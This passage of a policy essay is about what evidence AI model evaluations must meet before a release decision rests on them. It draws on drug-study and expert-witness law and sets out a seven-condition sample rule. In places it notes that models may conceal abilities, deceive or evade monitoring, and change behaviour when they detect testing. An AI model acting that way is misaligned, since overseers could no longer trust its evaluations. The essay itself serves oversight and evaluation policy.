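The other main argument concerns classified information. An official may know from intelligence that a foreign group is trying to use a particular model, and can't publish that without warning the group. Keeping a benchmark secret also stops developers from training a model to pass it. Sexton accepts that release decisions should draw on classified information, and he counts easier access to it as an advantage of giving the job to CAISI instead of private auditors.

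The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. Officials could keep both secret and still publish who decides, which risks they consider and what a developer can do about an adverse result. A White House official said the framework was unclassified. The administration may be keeping it private partly to protect the companies' confidential information, but it could remove those details and publish the rest.

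Sexton's alternatives would not solve the problem by themselves. He wants CAISI's budget raised from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. A single $1.9 million laboratory trial with novices would use about an eighth of the current budget. He concedes that if CAISI gained the power to block releases, a president could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Mandatory review could then make political interference easier, since companies would lose even the formal right to refuse.

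Sexton also considers licensed private auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. This separates finding a danger from acting on it. But the developers would pay the auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and a politician would still make the final decision. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

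His own proposal has a similar gap. He wants an independent evaluation to determine whether a model is safe to release, and he lists sensible requirements, such as transparency and time limits on any decision to block a model. He doesn't say which attackers or targets the evaluation should consider, or how many times a model must fail before it is considered safe. CAISI could meet every requirement on his list and still clear a model because it failed in ten attempts to attack a network without defenders.

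## Writing admissibility conditions

Sexton would require testing but does not settle what a test has to show. American law already sets conditions of this kind for studies of new medicines and for expert witnesses in federal courts, and both have been around long enough to see where such rules go wrong.

### Studies of new medicines

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, the manufacturer must show in "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it works. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose is to distinguish the drug's effect from other influences, such as spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect or biased observation. Most people with a cold get better within a fortnight, so a study in which everyone took a cold pill and recovered would not show that the pill worked.

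The regulation requires researchers conducting such a study to state their aims and plan of analysis, compare the drug with a suitable control, guard against bias and measure the outcome reliably. The manufacturer must also standardise the drug's identity, strength and purity, so that the result applies to a known product. Uncontrolled studies may support an approval but can't be its only basis.

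FDA's requirements for studies of whether a drug works are true admissibility conditions. *New drug and antibiotic regulations* limit a company that wants a hearing to contest FDA's view of whether its drug works to studies that meet "all of the precise requirements", unless the agency has already waived a requirement. Letters from grateful patients would not get the company a hearing, however many it had.

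The required amount of evidence is more flexible. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence as a way to meet the standard. Under the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations, FDA must apply some of its usual grounds for refusal differently to medicines for life-threatening illnesses.

### Expert witnesses

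In an American federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions, and JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court’s “Gatekeeping” Responsibility* reproduces the version in force since December 2023. The side calling the expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the court and is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

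In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might ask whether anyone can test a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether people in the field accept it. An expert who claimed that a model can't break into banks because it failed on a cyber range would do well on testing, since another team could repeat the exercise. The error rate would be harder to establish, because the expert would need to know how often models that can break into banks fail on that range, and few such models exist to try.

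The "more likely than not" standard applies to the soundness of the evidence, not to its conclusion. A judge can admit a sound test that puts the chance of danger at 28%. A rule for AI should also treat the two probabilities separately, because an official may reasonably insist that a test be probably sound and still restrict a model over a 10% risk.

The courts' experience also offers warnings about drafting. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that wanted stricter screening, reviewed more than 1,000 federal opinions from 2020. In 65% of them the court did not cite the required standard of proof, and in 6% it cited both that standard and a contradictory presumption in favour of admission (JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard*). Part of the cause was that the rule did not mention the standard and *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote, as a memorandum quoted in the Federalist Society's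 *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* points out.

The other warning is that conditions meant to bind people have to be in the rule itself, not in accompanying guidance. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a project for the president's science advisers, wanted standards to keep forensic experts from overstating their findings. He asked whether the rules committee could change a comma in Rule 702 and then attach a long explanatory note containing the standards. The committee's policy didn't allow this, because its notes may only explain changes to the text.

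### What carries over to AI models

Most of the medicines list also applies to evaluations of AI models. Testers can write their plan in advance, compare a model with an older one or with human experts, and have people score the attempts without knowing which model made them.

Standardising the product is harder. A tablet stays the same after approval, but an AI developer can change a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions overnight without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this configuration drift and warns that modest changes can materially alter the potential for misuse. An AI rule therefore has to define "version" as the whole product, not just the weights.

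The most obvious difference is time, since frontier models come out weeks or months apart, while a large clinical trial takes years. Short release cycles rule out a year-long trial before each launch, but they leave time to improve sampling with a few dozen more runs, because testers can run many attempts at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, and with enough computers they could finish within a few days.

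Blinding also protects a drug trial better than it would protect a test of a model. Patients all know they are in a trial, but they can't favour the drug or the placebo if they don't know which one they have. A model's results may change just because it detects that it is being tested.

The courts' test of general acceptance is a poor fit for release decisions, because methods for evaluating frontier models are so new that applying it strictly would exclude nearly all of them. Courts can also rely on the opposing side to cross-examine an expert and call its own. In a release decision, often nobody has both access to the model and a reason to object, so decision-makers have to rely more on the evaluator's written declarations.

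### Who would apply the conditions

Several proposals would give somebody the power to apply conditions like these. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two proposals from June. OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would license private verifiers. The companies that signed the White House accord in September choose their own auditors.

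| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Whether a bad result can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic's framework | The government's testing regime | Yes, and the government can reverse a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Only if the commerce secretary issues an emergency order |
| White House accord | Auditors without a government licence | Not under its published terms |

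OpenAI's blueprint sets CAISI a deadline, and a developer may launch if CAISI misses it. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to meet the deadline. A developer could also benefit from handing over the wrong checkpoint and spending two weeks fixing the mistake, because that would leave less time for the evaluation. The evaluation period should start only when the evaluator has working access to the right version.

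More broadly, Khan objects that the blueprint relies on methods and definitions that don't exist yet. It never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, for which the government had still not settled on a definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Sexton thinks private verifiers might be better protected from political pressure than CAISI, but would have more trouble getting classified information. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* prefers the accord's unlicensed auditors because a licensing scheme can become rigid. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises. That would help if a company skipped its audit, but not if it chose a lenient auditor.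 For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. A certificate shows that a firm is competent, but even a competent firm can have too little time for testing or be given the wrong checkpoint.

Brundage and colleagues address the quality of the evidence more directly. They define four AI Assurance Levels for company-wide audits and give very uncertain cost estimates.

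| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
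| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

One estimate from January 2026 was that auditors could already work at the lowest audit level, and that the highest might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Both periods were shorter than a typical audit at the lowest level, so neither evaluation could easily have supported a rule-out claim.

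The sample conclusion for the lowest audit level is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Many readers would find that more reassuring than they should, since such an audit can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. The levels are more useful as background to a release decision. At the second level, auditors check that the models they examine are the ones the company deploys. A company that passed this check could much more quickly satisfy a condition that the tested and released versions match at each launch.

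In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI set out to help develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" and wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for developing best practice before binding rules. He argues that premature rules may be badly designed, but waiting for mature research could take decades, so companies should adopt rough practices early and keep revising them.

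That makes sense for test tasks, which go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would update its evaluations every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. American agencies can hardly revise binding rules that often because, as Khan notes, they must consult the public and give reasons for each change. But a duty to report the number of runs or the tested version doesn't need quarterly revision, and a voluntary practice doesn't bind developers that decline to follow it. An agency could put the stable conditions in a binding rule and the test tasks in guidance.

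### A sample rule

The following draft includes only conditions that an evaluator could meet within a few weeks. A release decision may rest on an evaluation as evidence for a stated claim only if the evaluation more likely than not meets all seven conditions.

1. The evaluator records the claim, the scoring rule and the result that would support the claim before the first run. Otherwise a tester can wait for the result and then pick a claim that fits it.
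2. The evaluator identifies the version tested, including its filters and tools, and the developer lists every difference from the version it will release. An earlier checkpoint may support a claim that the released model can do something, since further training usually adds ability, unless the developer shows that the ability has gone. Only the release version may support a claim that the model cannot do something, or any claim about its safeguards.
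3. The report lists every known departure from the real situation and states whether each probably raised or lowered the result. If the test was easier than reality, a success supports only a claim about the easier conditions. If it was harder, a failure supports only a claim about the harder ones. This stops anyone from stretching a result in the direction in which the test was already biased.
4. A claim that a model can do something needs at least ten runs, with all of them reported, so that nobody can publish only the lucky one. A claim that it cannot needs enough runs to bring the one-sided 95% upper limit below the success rate named in the claim. For a rate of 5%, that means 59 straight failures.
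5. People read the transcript of every success and of a random sample of failures, and the report gives the numbers. A success may turn out to be cheating, and a failure may be a refusal or a broken server. AISI has released an open-source tool called Transect that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.
6. The evaluator declares who paid for the work, what other contracts it has with the developer, how many days it had, and what access it requested but didn't get. The condition is a declaration and not a ban, because nearly every evaluator depends on developers for access and a strict ban could leave nobody to do the testing.
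7. A finding that a model cannot do something, or that its safeguards work, lapses after three months, or sooner if the developer changes a relevant part of the product. Attackers keep finding better tools and prompts, and even without them a product may drift. A finding that a model can do something doesn't lapse, because the same version will not lose the ability.

As with medicines, the agency could waive a condition, but only in writing and before seeing the result. An evaluation that fails a condition could still guide further testing and support other evidence.

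### Applying the rule to an invented file

Suppose an evaluator reports that Model Y took over a simulated company network in 4 of 12 runs, each time starting from a computer inside it. The network had no defenders and the model's safeguards were off. The evaluator tested an early checkpoint, which the developer then trained further. The evaluator recorded its plan in advance, read all 12 transcripts and declared its funding and access.

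| Claim about the released model | May a decision rest on the file? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack weakly defended networks from inside | Yes | Four genuine successes under those conditions |
| It can attack defended networks | No | The test was easier than the claim |
| It cannot attack defended networks | No | The model never faced defenders, and the checkpoint was early |
| Its safeguards stop such attacks, or fail to | No | The safeguards were off |

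The claim that the file does support is still slightly uncertain, because the test used an early checkpoint and the developer's later training may have weakened the model's hacking ability. A quick rerun of eight attempts on the final version would help. If the model still succeeded a third of the time, there would be only about a 4% chance that all eight attempts failed.

The model's eight failures in twelve runs on an undefended network do not establish that it *cannot* beat a real security team, though a developer might cite them as evidence. The model might fail against a security team most of the time, but how often depends on the team, and the file contains no information about the team. Even twelve failures in twelve runs would have been consistent with a success rate of up to 22% on the undefended network.

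The successes slightly raise the probability that the model could beat defenders, by whatever likelihood ratio the official thinks is fair. Under the rule, the official may count them alongside better evidence but may not restrict the model because of them alone.

The file's only evidence about safeguards is what could happen if they failed, so an official who reads it should ask for a test of the release version's safeguards.

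The file also shows why a rule has to specify its statistical method. Suppose the claim had been that the model succeeds on this network at least 10% of the time. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 4 successes in 12 runs is 9.9% to 65%, so the claim narrowly fails. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 12.3%, so the claim passes. Both methods are respectable, so if the rule leaves the choice open, a developer and a regulator will each pick the one that suits them.

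### How strict the rule should be

The main objection to strict conditions is that they can block protective action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued more generally in 2025 that regulators will neglect some risks if they may act only when the evidence meets a high standard, and that industries such as tobacco have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

The problem is worse for AI because developers control much of the evidence. A developer can make an evaluation inadmissible as evidence about its safeguards by giving testers an early checkpoint or only three days. The sample rule partly prevents this by letting successes on earlier checkpoints count. But it would still exclude AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as evidence about the shipped safeguards, so OpenAI would benefit from its own configuration fault.

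Perhaps nobody knows enough yet to write a strict rule. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares frontier models with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and accidents to make safe, and doubts that anyone can certify a model as "safe". This doubt is a good reason to avoid a rule based on whether a model is safe, but a weaker objection to a rule based on whether 12 runs support a particular claim about a particular network.

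Loose conditions also do harm, because an official with enough tests of varying quality can find one to justify almost any decision, and the affected company can't show that the decision was wrong. Sexton's fear of political favouritism comes from such a decision, the suspension of Fable 5. Under a written standard, a company could at least object that a test had missed a specific condition, but the danger would remain. Federal judges with secure jobs applied Rule 702 unevenly for years, and officials who answer to a president have stronger reasons to bend a rule.

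Much of the dispute goes away if restricting a model and clearing it have different bars. American drug law has a version of this. A manufacturer needs full studies to get approval, but the health secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately over an imminent hazard and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. For AI models, the bars might look like this:

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
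| Hold or suspend a model for up to 30 days | One credible finding and published reasons, even if the finding fails some conditions |
| Restrict it for longer | An evaluation that meets the rule for a claim that the model can do something dangerous |
| Clear it for general release | Evaluations that meet the rule for a claim that it cannot, or that its shipped safeguards work |
| Clear it for publication of its weights | Evaluations that meet the rule for a claim that it cannot, with safeguards removed |

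The invented file would justify a longer restriction if officials thought attacks on weakly defended firms were harmful enough, but it would not justify approving Model Y for any use. A reported jailbreak like the one that led to the Fable 5 order would justify a hold, and the government would then have 30 days to find out how serious the jailbreak was.

The low standard of evidence for short holds is the weakest part of this scheme. A government that disliked a company could order one hold after another, each based on slight new evidence. The rules could bar officials from using the same finding twice and let a court review any second hold within a year. Neither limit would fully protect a company whose product loses most of its customers in the first month. Thirty days is a long time when competitors launch new models every few weeks, so ten days might be fairer where testers can check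 the finding quickly.

The high bar for clearance could also keep useful models off the market. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra could pass only because of its safeguards, and a three-month expiry would require proving that they work four times a year. This would be expensive, though most of the work could be rerunning automated attacks and adding new ones.

Models with published weights are a harder case. A finding that expires after three months is of little use when nobody can withdraw the model, so the evaluator would have to allow for later improvements in tools and for users who retrain the model to restore capabilities its developer removed. Some open models would never meet that standard. Whether it is too strict depends on how much good those models do, which tests of their hacking skills can't measure.
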